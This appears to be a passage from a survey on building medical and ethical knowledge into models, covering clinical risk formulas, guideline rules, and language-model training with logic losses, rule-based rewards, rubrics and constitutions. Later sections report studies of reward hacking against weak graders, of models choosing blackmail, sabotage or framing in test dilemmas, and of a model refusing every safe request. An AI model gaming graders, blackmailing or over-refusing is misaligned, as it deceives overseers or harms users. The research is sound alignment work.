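Mei and colleagues trained every model on 3,301 patients and tested it on the other 842, using four sets of inputs. The first set contained the seven risk factors from the formula that varied between patients. The other three added the patients' earlier diagnoses, represented as 22 broad groups, 822 detailed codes or the 20 most informative codes. The table gives the AUC on the test patients.

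| Model | 7 risk factors | + 22 groups | + 822 codes | + 20 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| Logistic regression, score as input | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| Plain network | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| Network, score as input | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.721 |
| Teacher | 0.644 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| Student | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
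| Joint target (KENN) | 0.692 | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.723 |
| Vote | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.637 | 0.716 |

The paper emphasises the improvement in AUC from 0.653 for the formula to 0.723 for the best injected models. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the local data, since logistic regression reached 0.722 and the plain network 0.720 with the same 20 codes and no formula. All the figures come from a single split of the patients, and an AUC near 0.72 on a test group of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a difference of 0.001 to 0.003 is still too small to be good evidence that injecting the formula helped.

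The score was useless as an input because the models already had every risk factor that varied between patients. Voting lowered the AUC because it mixed a better prediction with a worse one.

The run with 822 codes is the exception. The plain network overfitted badly, with an AUC of 0.885 on the training patients and 0.674 on the test patients. The student and the joint-target network both had AUCs of about 0.77 on the training patients and about 0.70 on the test patients. Training with the score seems to have reduced overfitting to accidental patterns among the codes. Without a control, such as training on random scores, it is unclear how much the formula's medical content contributed. Choosing 20 codes worked better than injecting the formula into a network with all 822.

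### Refitting the formula

A hospital can also keep the formula and let local data correct it. In the simplest version, the correction consists of a few numbers:

risk = 1 − S^exp(b·(patient's score − mean score)),

where S and the mean score now come from local patients, and b stretches or shrinks the differences between people.

In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested and refitted the Pooled Cohort Equations using data from 79,497 people in the Kailuan community in China. Over ten years, the observed risk was 65% of the predicted risk for men and 85% for women. They refitted the formula on 60% of the people and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results for men; the first row covers all the men in the study.

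| Formula | Observed risk / predicted risk | Average gap between predicted and observed risk | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 3.6 points | 0.675 |
| Local S and mean score | 0.98 | 1.5 points | 0.677 |
| Local S and fitted b | 1.00 | 0.3 points | 0.677 |

The C-index hardly changes because refitting alters the men's risks but not their ranking. For men, b was about 0.65, so the original formula exaggerated the differences between them. If S is 0.97 locally, a man whose score is 0.7 above the mean has a risk of 4.7%, about half the original 9.8%.

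Estimating so few numbers takes relatively little data, but adjusting them can't correct the weight of a single factor, such as smoking. A network can do this if its output g is added to the score inside the exponential. For the patient with a 9.8% risk, limiting g to between −0.5 and 0.5 would keep the new prediction between 6.1% and 15.7%, whatever the network learned.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily rank people's risk better. Li and colleagues also added two blood measures to the score, one related to insulin resistance and one to inflammation, but the C-index did not rise significantly. They report that predicted risks matched observed risks more closely (better calibration), although they fitted and tested these extended models on the same people, which favours the models.

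### Fixed signs and published effect sizes

The direction of an effect is a weaker form of knowledge than a full risk formula. A monotone network can guarantee that smoking never lowers the predicted risk, without specifying how much smoking raises it. This would have been useful for Mei and colleagues' patients. In one of their analyses, smoking multiplied the rate of disease by 0.98, a tiny benefit if taken literally, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.35 was also compatible with moderate harm. Requiring that smoking never lower the risk would therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly. Imposing the formula itself would have been riskier, because its factor of 1.9 for 55-year-old white men lies outside the interval.

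Published effect sizes fall between a sign and a full formula. They often come from meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate of how strongly a factor affects an outcome. Guimbaud, Plantevit and colleagues (2025), in *SEANN*, put such estimates into the loss function. If a rise of one unit in a factor should change the outcome by v, their additional term is the average over all training patients of

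(f(x with the factor raised by h) − f(x) − v·h)²,

where f is the network's prediction. They adapt the term for odds ratios and risk ratios, two other common ways of reporting an effect. The term specifies the difference between two predictions but neither prediction itself. It is therefore structure-level knowledge, which training enforces as a soft constraint at sampled inputs.

Guimbaud and colleagues propose weights based on the logarithm of the amount of evidence, which keeps the larger source from dominating the smaller one. For the local data, the amount is the number of patients times the number of variables. With 600 patients, four variables and one meta-analysis of a million people, the local data get a weight of 0.36 and the published effect 0.64.

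The method was tested only on artificial data, in which mercury raises the risk of a disease and eating fish lowers it. People who eat more fish also take in more mercury, with a correlation of 0.8. The published effects did not improve predictions when all values were available, but they raised the AUC from 0.915 to 0.950 when half of the values were missing.

In another test, the network was not given data on how much fish people ate. Each unit of mercury raises the outcome by 1, and each unit of fish lowers it by 2. When fish is missing, mercury partly stands in for it and looks protective, with an apparent effect of 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Forcing the effect to be +1 corrects the sign but makes predictions worse. The unexplained variance due to mercury and fish rises from 1.44 to 4.

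Guimbaud and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network a second, unconstrained copy of mercury intake. The first copy can then have the true effect of +1, while the second has an effect of −1.6 and stands in for fish consumption, which is missing from the inputs. Both copies have the same value for a real person, so the predicted risk still falls as mercury rises. This is correct for predicting who will fall ill, because people with more mercury eat more fish. To estimate what additional mercury would do to someone, one raises the first copy and leaves the second unchanged.

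The researchers always supplied the true effects, so they didn't test what would happen if a published estimate were wrong. Using a single effect size also assumes that a factor matters equally for everyone, but in the Pooled Cohort Equations, the effect of smoking shrinks with age.

### Diabetes rules at every stage

Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, compared eight places where medical knowledge can enter a model. Their data were the records of 768 Pima women, and the task was to predict a diagnosis of diabetes within five years. Two rules came from public health guidelines:

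- A body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126 mean diabetes.
- A body mass index of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100 mean no diabetes.

The rules apply to 35% of the women and are correct for 26%. The table gives each model's accuracy and recall (the share of diabetes cases it finds) without and with the added knowledge.

| Use of knowledge | Accuracy | Recall |
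|---|---|---|
| Clinical ranges replace exact measurements | 71.2% → 68.8% | 66.4% → 63.2% |
| Known causes help fill in missing values | 71.3% → 72.0% | 63.9% → 64.1% |
| Skin thickness left out as irrelevant | 76.2% → 77.0% | 68.0% → 69.3% |
| Insulin-sensitivity formula replaces three inputs | 72.1% → 71.9% | 64.2% → 65.0% |
| Loss gives more weight to cases the rules get right | 76.4% → 75.4% | 59.7% → 72.1% |
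| Decision tree begins with the rules | 71.3% → 69.5% | 66.8% → 67.0% |
| Rules and network vote | 76.5% → 75.9% | 59.8% → 66.8% |
| Predictions that contradict the rules discarded | 76.7% → 77.9% | 60.3% → 64.7% |

Only the last method raised accuracy significantly, and it did so partly by discarding 5.5% of the predictions. Its two figures therefore cover different groups of women.

The change to the loss had the largest effect on recall. It multiplies a woman's loss by four if the rules predict her outcome correctly, which is the same as including her four times in the training data. This makes it an instance-level method, although the knowledge consists of rules. The loss does not penalise the network for contradicting a rule.

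Much of the higher recall may come from the larger share of diabetes cases in the training data rather than from the rules' content. The rules are right for about 200 women, of whom roughly three quarters have diabetes. Counting these women four times raises the share of diabetes cases from 35% to about 53%. A network trained on such data predicts diabetes more often, so it finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. Precision fell from 69% to 63%. Lowering the threshold at which the plain network predicts diabetes might have had a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

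In the vote, the rules contribute 1 for diabetes, 0 for no diabetes and 0.5 if neither applies. The combined model predicts diabetes if this number plus the network's probability is at least 1, so the network has no influence when the rules predict diabetes. The combined model is right whenever the rules are right, but it also repeats all their mistakes, which affect about 9% of the women. It was most useful with little data. On random samples of 200 women, its performance stayed stable, while the network's performance on its own dropped sharply.

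Sirocchi and colleagues found several conflicting guidelines for diabetes, most of them written in ordinary prose. They chose one that earlier researchers had already turned into logical rules, although it was neither the latest nor the most complete. They expect that this choice strongly affected the results.

### Measuring agreement with a protocol

A hospital may hesitate to use a more accurate model if the model makes mistakes that the existing protocol would have avoided. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, therefore proposed relative accuracy, the share of the cases the protocol gets right that the model also gets right. They used the same data and rules as the diabetes study, and a similar loss with a smaller additional weight.

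The added weight raised relative accuracy from 90.3% to 96.5%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 76%. With much larger weights, relative accuracy kept rising but ordinary accuracy fell below that of the plain network. The plain network already made no mistakes on the healthy women whom the protocol classified correctly, so all of the gain came from recognising more diabetes cases. Relative accuracy excludes every case where the protocol gives a wrong answer or none, so it can't replace the usual measures.

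The paper also checks whether a model bases its answers on the same criteria as the protocol. A decision tree first approximates the network with a few rules. The method then splits each measurement's range into intervals at every threshold in the tree's or the protocol's rules, and marks which intervals each rule allows.

Suppose the protocol requires a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126, while the network's rule requires only a glucose level of at least 140. These thresholds create two intervals for body mass index and three for glucose. A mark of 1 means the rule allows values in that interval, and 0 means it does not. The protocol's marks are 0, 1 for body mass index and 0, 1, 1 for glucose, and the network's are 1, 1 for body mass index and 0, 0, 1 for glucose. The marks match in three of the five intervals, so the similarity is 0.6. The final score is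 the average similarity over all patients whom both sets of rules cover.

The network with the modified loss was closer to the protocol on this measure, even when both networks gave the right answer. But the decision tree only approximates the network, agreeing with it on somewhat more than 85% of predictions. High similarity is therefore weaker evidence about how the network makes its predictions than about how the tree does.

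### Rules for the course of treatment

Guidelines also cover the order and timing of treatment. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* used Logic Tensor Networks, which turn rules into fuzzy logic, to predict whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would need intensive care. The predictions were based on the first steps of each patient's treatment, taken from one hospital's records. The table gives averages over five runs with the same type of network.

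| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 81.5% | 73.7 |
| Data and semantic loss | 78.6% | 67.7 |
| Logic Tensor Network without medical rules | 80.3% | 74.5 |
| Logic Tensor Network with six rules | 93.2% | 92.1 |

Most of the improvement came from rules that mention the outcome itself. Using rules only to create additional inputs had little effect.

The large gain depends on an unusual test set. The researchers combined randomly chosen cases with others selected because they obeyed the rules. Rule-obeying cases made up only 3.18% or 4.55% of the training data (the paper gives both figures), so the 93.2% is not an estimate of accuracy on the hospital's usual patients. The result shows that a network can learn a pattern from rules in the loss even when its training records hardly contain that pattern, which would be useful after a guideline changes. The researchers did not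 test the simplest alternative, applying the rules to the finished predictions, which might also have done well on this test set.

### When asthma seems to protect

Medical records can contradict medical knowledge. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a well-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk. The records did show this pattern, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

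Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients, but that the patients with asthma receive intensive care, which reduces their death rate to 6%. A network trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict a 6% risk for them. If the hospital then sent them home because of this prediction, their risk would be at least 20%.

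More records of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same treatment decisions. Cross-validation, the usual safeguard against a bad formula, fails for the same reason. A rule that asthma never lowers the risk makes predictions worse on past patients, so cross-validation would give it little or no weight. The guideline should take precedence over the data here because doctors had already acted on the patients' asthma, and the new prediction would change how they treat patients.

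Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature, so doctors can find the one for asthma and correct it. An ordinary network has no separate contribution for asthma to correct. Fixing the sign of the asthma input's effect may not be enough, because inputs such as inhaler use or earlier hospital visits can identify the same patients. These inputs would then restore the misleading pattern, as the second copy of mercury intake did.

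In Mei and colleagues' data, diabetic patients who took drugs for high blood pressure had 0.72 times the rate of heart disease and stroke of comparable patients who did not, or 0.88 times when the analysis included the diagnosis of high blood pressure. In the Pooled Cohort Equations for white men, treatment at a measured pressure of 140 instead raises the rate by about 18%, probably because treated patients have had a more serious problem for longer. Neither result measures the drugs' effect. A fixed sign for this input, positive or negative, would be hard to justify.

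The 2013 guideline also grades its recommendations, from strong with high certainty to expert opinion where evidence is lacking. These grades could help developers decide which rules to build in as hard constraints and which to use as penalties. Goff and colleagues also state that guidelines don't replace clinical judgment and that departing from them may be appropriate, so a network that can never depart from a guideline is stricter than they intended.

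### When the formula does not fit

The Kailuan results look like the opposite case, in which the data should correct the formula. The Pooled Cohort Equations predicted far more heart attacks and strokes than occurred. Treatment is unlikely to be the main reason, because only 0.8% of participants took cholesterol-lowering drugs at the start and 11% took blood pressure drugs. Undercounting could explain part of the gap, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some events.

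The correction may not apply elsewhere, even in the same country. Li and colleagues cite a study of 11,169 adults in rural northern China in which the same equations underestimated risk by 76% in men and 88% in women. Refitting the equations did not solve the problem. In that population, a network trained on Kailuan's corrected scores would underestimate risk even more than the equations did.

In the United States, statin treatment makes it harder to tell which risk formula is right. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a large cohort study from 2025, found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk overall. Among people who did not take statins, the main cholesterol-lowering drugs, these equations were close to the observed risk except in the highest tenth, while the PREVENT equations underestimated it. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe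 a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. If a hospital refits a formula on all its patients, many of whom take statins, the predicted risks will fall. Doctors may then withhold statins from people whose risk would be low only if they took one.

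## Written rules in the training of language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far, selects one and repeats. Developers want these models to follow many kinds of written rules, from simple logic to clinical guidelines and codes of conduct. They have turned such rules into loss functions, scores for finished replies, and training texts.

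### Logic losses for text

The semantic loss requires the probability that a network's answer satisfies a formula. If the network predicts its outputs independently, a compiled circuit can often compute this probability quickly. In a language model, however, each word depends on the earlier ones. Finding the probability that the third word is "not" requires summing over every possible pair of words before it, which is 2.5 billion pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000.

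*A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) approximates this probability around a single text sampled from the model. The method computes the probability of every alternative at each position while keeping the other positions fixed. It then treats these probabilities as independent, which makes the circuit usable again.

Suppose a model writes two words, each "red" or "blue", and the rule is that they must differ. The first word is "red" with probability 0.6. The second is "red" with probability 0.3 after "red" and 0.8 after "blue". The model satisfies the rule with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74. If it writes "red, blue", the first word is "red" with probability 0.84 given the second, and the second is "blue" with probability 0.7 given the first. The approximation treats the two words as independent and gives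 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.64. Averaging over more samples would not remove the error, because the average over all possible texts, weighted by their probability, is 0.56.

The approximation still helped in practice. The table compares networks trained with the ordinary semantic loss, which predict a whole answer at once, to networks trained with the approximation, which predict it step by step.

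| Task | Prediction | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solved | At once | 16.8% | 22.1% |
| | Step by step | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| Shortest Warcraft path found | At once | 55.0% | 59.4% |
| | Step by step | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Valid Warcraft path | At once | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| | Step by step | 76.6% | 79.0% |

Most of the improvement in valid paths comes from predicting them step by step. The semantic probabilistic layer described earlier still did better on both measures.

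Ahmed and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to avoid a list of slurs and swear words. They measured the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. This share was 34.1% for the original model and 14.1% after fine-tuning (further training) on its own non-toxic text. Adding the word rule to the fine-tuning reduced it to 9.8%. Blocking the listed words in the original model's output, a hard constraint, only reduced the share to 27.9%, because text can be toxic without them.

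Exact counting is easy for a rule that concerns only the next token, because it only requires adding up the probabilities of the permitted tokens. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) uses this sum to split cross-entropy into two parts. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.8 and the correct one has 0.4, the loss of 0.92 consists of −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the probability given to forbidden tokens and −log(0.4/0.8) = 0.69 for the choice among permitted ones. The first part is the semantic loss for that token. If a program blocks forbidden tokens during generation, training needs only the second part. But for many rules, one can't tell which token is wrong until the text is complete.

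### Consistent answers to separate questions

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) avoid the counting problem by asking the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Is an albatross an animal?". Each question has its own prompt, so they can multiply the answers' probabilities to compute the semantic loss exactly. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model, on facts and rules about everyday things. All scores below run from 0 to 1. The last column averages six measures, including the three shown.

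| Model and training | Facts (F1) | Obeys implications | Opposite answers to a statement and its negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, no fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 70 billion weights, no fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

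The model trained only on implications gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It may have ignored the word "not". The implication rule in this experiment fixes the first fact at its known value. If that fact is true, the rule requires "yes" to both questions, so it reduces to two labels. The negation rule does not reduce to labels, because it requires the two answers to differ without specifying either one.

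Training with both rules raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 52 to 62, although Calanzone and colleagues write that their training doesn't harm fluency. Training with labelled facts alone raised it to 117.

*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency, observes that the usual training objectives treat each input independently, but consistency is a relation between several answers. It recommends keeping the ordinary loss alongside any consistency loss to prevent trivial solutions. For example, a model that answers "yes" to every question satisfies every implication between positive statements.

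### Rules as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score called a reward for each, and learns to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward can be 1 if a reply satisfies a rule and 0 if it doesn't, because the average reward still changes gradually with the probabilities of the replies. This average is the probability that a reply satisfies the rule, and the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Reinforcement learning estimates the average from sampled replies, so the rule doesn't have to be a formula as long as something can judge whether a reply satisfies it.

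In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned a written policy on unsafe requests into part of the training reward. They broke the policy into propositions such as "the reply contains a statement of inability to comply" and "the reply contains judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Multiplying these estimates gives the probabilities of broader classes of reply, and the rule score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. In one version, the weights were 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for acceptable content in a poor style, −1/3 for an unacceptable but harmless reply, and −1 for disallowed content. The total reward is the rule score plus a helpfulness score from a model trained on people's preferences.

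If a user asks for help with a crime and the model refuses with a lecture, the grader might assign probabilities of 0.95 to "refuses" and 0.9 to "judgmental". The reply then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 of being ideal, 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of being badly phrased, and 0.05 of being unacceptable. Its rule score is 0.095 + 0.855/3 − 0.05/3 ≈ 0.36. The table compares this reply with two others, using invented helpfulness scores.

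| Reply | Helpfulness | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Instructions for the crime | 1.5 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The rules reverse the ranking that helpfulness alone would give. With a helpfulness score of 2.5, however, the criminal instructions would score higher overall. Mu and colleagues therefore usually fitted the weights to examples, applying a penalty whenever a better reply did not outscore a worse one by at least 1.

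Human evaluators compared three versions of a large model. F1 combines the first two columns.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Turning a rule into labelled examples can lose part of the rule, as the first model trained on human ratings showed. It refused every safe request in the evaluation. The annotators had followed detailed instructions, but only a third of the safe requests in their data included a refusal rated as a bad reply. The training data therefore contained too little evidence that unnecessary refusals were wrong, and the researchers had to add more by hand. A rule in the reward doesn't have this problem, because the grader penalises every unnecessary refusal the model writes.

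The grader has to be good, though. The largest one judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

### Rubrics and clinical guidelines

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used checklists called rubrics to reward replies to medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets.

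They tested the method on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection with scoring criteria written by doctors. Training with a grader's overall rating of each reply scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the grader could see a reference answer. Training with rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. In a separate comparison, using one list of general criteria for all questions, such as "the response contains correct information", did worse than using criteria written for each question. The successful rubrics look like rules, but each applies to a single example, so they are close to instance-level knowledge.

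*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started from clinical guidelines, the kind of knowledge that Mei and colleagues had hoped to inject directly. A language model turned each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a short program, with conditions such as "age at least 65". The researchers ran the programs on invented patients to obtain correct answers, and made pairs of cases in which changing one fact about the patient changes the recommendation. The model being trained learned first from worked solutions and then from a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on four medical tests.

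| Use of guidelines | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the guideline text | 48.5% |
| Looking up guidelines during the test | 54.1% |
| Rewards for following guideline steps | 56.2% |
| Answers computed by programs | 58.8% |

The best method converts structure-level knowledge into labels before training the model on it. A program can produce as many labels as needed and cover every branch of a guideline, which removes much of the usual disadvantage of labels. The result for guideline text is a less fair test of learning from prose, because continued training on documents can also make a model worse at answering questions.

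A model rewarded for correct answers can reach them without following the guideline's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), which uses criteria for choosing medical scans, therefore also tests rewards for explanations that resemble reference examples. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) found that following guidelines and answering correctly behave as separate training objectives. Its method improved both, but any mistake in the generated guideline steps becomes part of the reward.

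### Gaming the rules

A model can earn a high reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger judges to recheck every criterion that a model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its grader. On medical questions, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The most common mistake, about a third of cases, was to accept a reply that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, which a compiled formula would not do.

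A better grader can't correct a bad rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but the same judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for accuracy. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including specified content, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this imbalance may not explain the results, and they ran each experiment only once.

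One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), omits random criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its replies to a fixed list, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

### Principles as text

Companies also train models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in prose the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing such a text, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which text the documents had discussed.

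*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training on older Claude models. The tests are fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
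| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model takes no actions. Training on these data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. Claude rewrote each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and this step was crucial: without it, the rate was 19%. Because the trained model learned the principles largely from carefully written examples, the experiment compares teaching actions with teaching reasons more than it compares cases with rules.

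Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs is closer to teaching the principles themselves. In a separate experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The gains from training on dilemmas resembling the test did not carry over to automated audits of behaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. Training on constitution documents, followed by fine-tuning, improved every measure in a shorter audit, and the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

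Alignment training can generalise poorly even when it nearly eliminates the behaviour it targets. After training on dilemmas similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The researchers acknowledge that their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

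### Levels of knowledge when the rule is prose

The distinction between instance-level and structure-level knowledge still applies to logic losses. The negation rule relates two answers, and training enforces it on sampled questions. Blocking a list of words enforces a rule by construction, because the model cannot output those words.

Rewards are harder to classify. OpenAI's propositions apply to every reply of a certain kind, but the model being trained receives only a number for each reply it writes. That number is instance-level, but it doesn't identify a correct reply as a label would, and many replies can receive the same reward. The grader can also score replies that nobody anticipated, which a fixed set of labels can't cover.

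Training documents can state the rule itself, but the model is trained to predict the rule's words. Suppose a document states that patients with a penicillin allergy must not receive amoxicillin. The loss falls when the model predicts this sentence correctly, even if it would still prescribe amoxicillin to such a patient. The rule's content is structure-level, but the loss contains one label per token and never compares the model's prescriptions with the rule. Any effect on prescriptions depends on how the model generalizes from predicting the rule to prescribing drugs.

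Prose also lacks the fixed meaning of a compiled formula. A circuit determines which answers satisfy "exactly one of three", but two competent readers can disagree about whether a refusal is judgmental. A developer can therefore test whether a model follows a prose principle only on particular cases, and needs a judge whose reading of the principle may be wrong.
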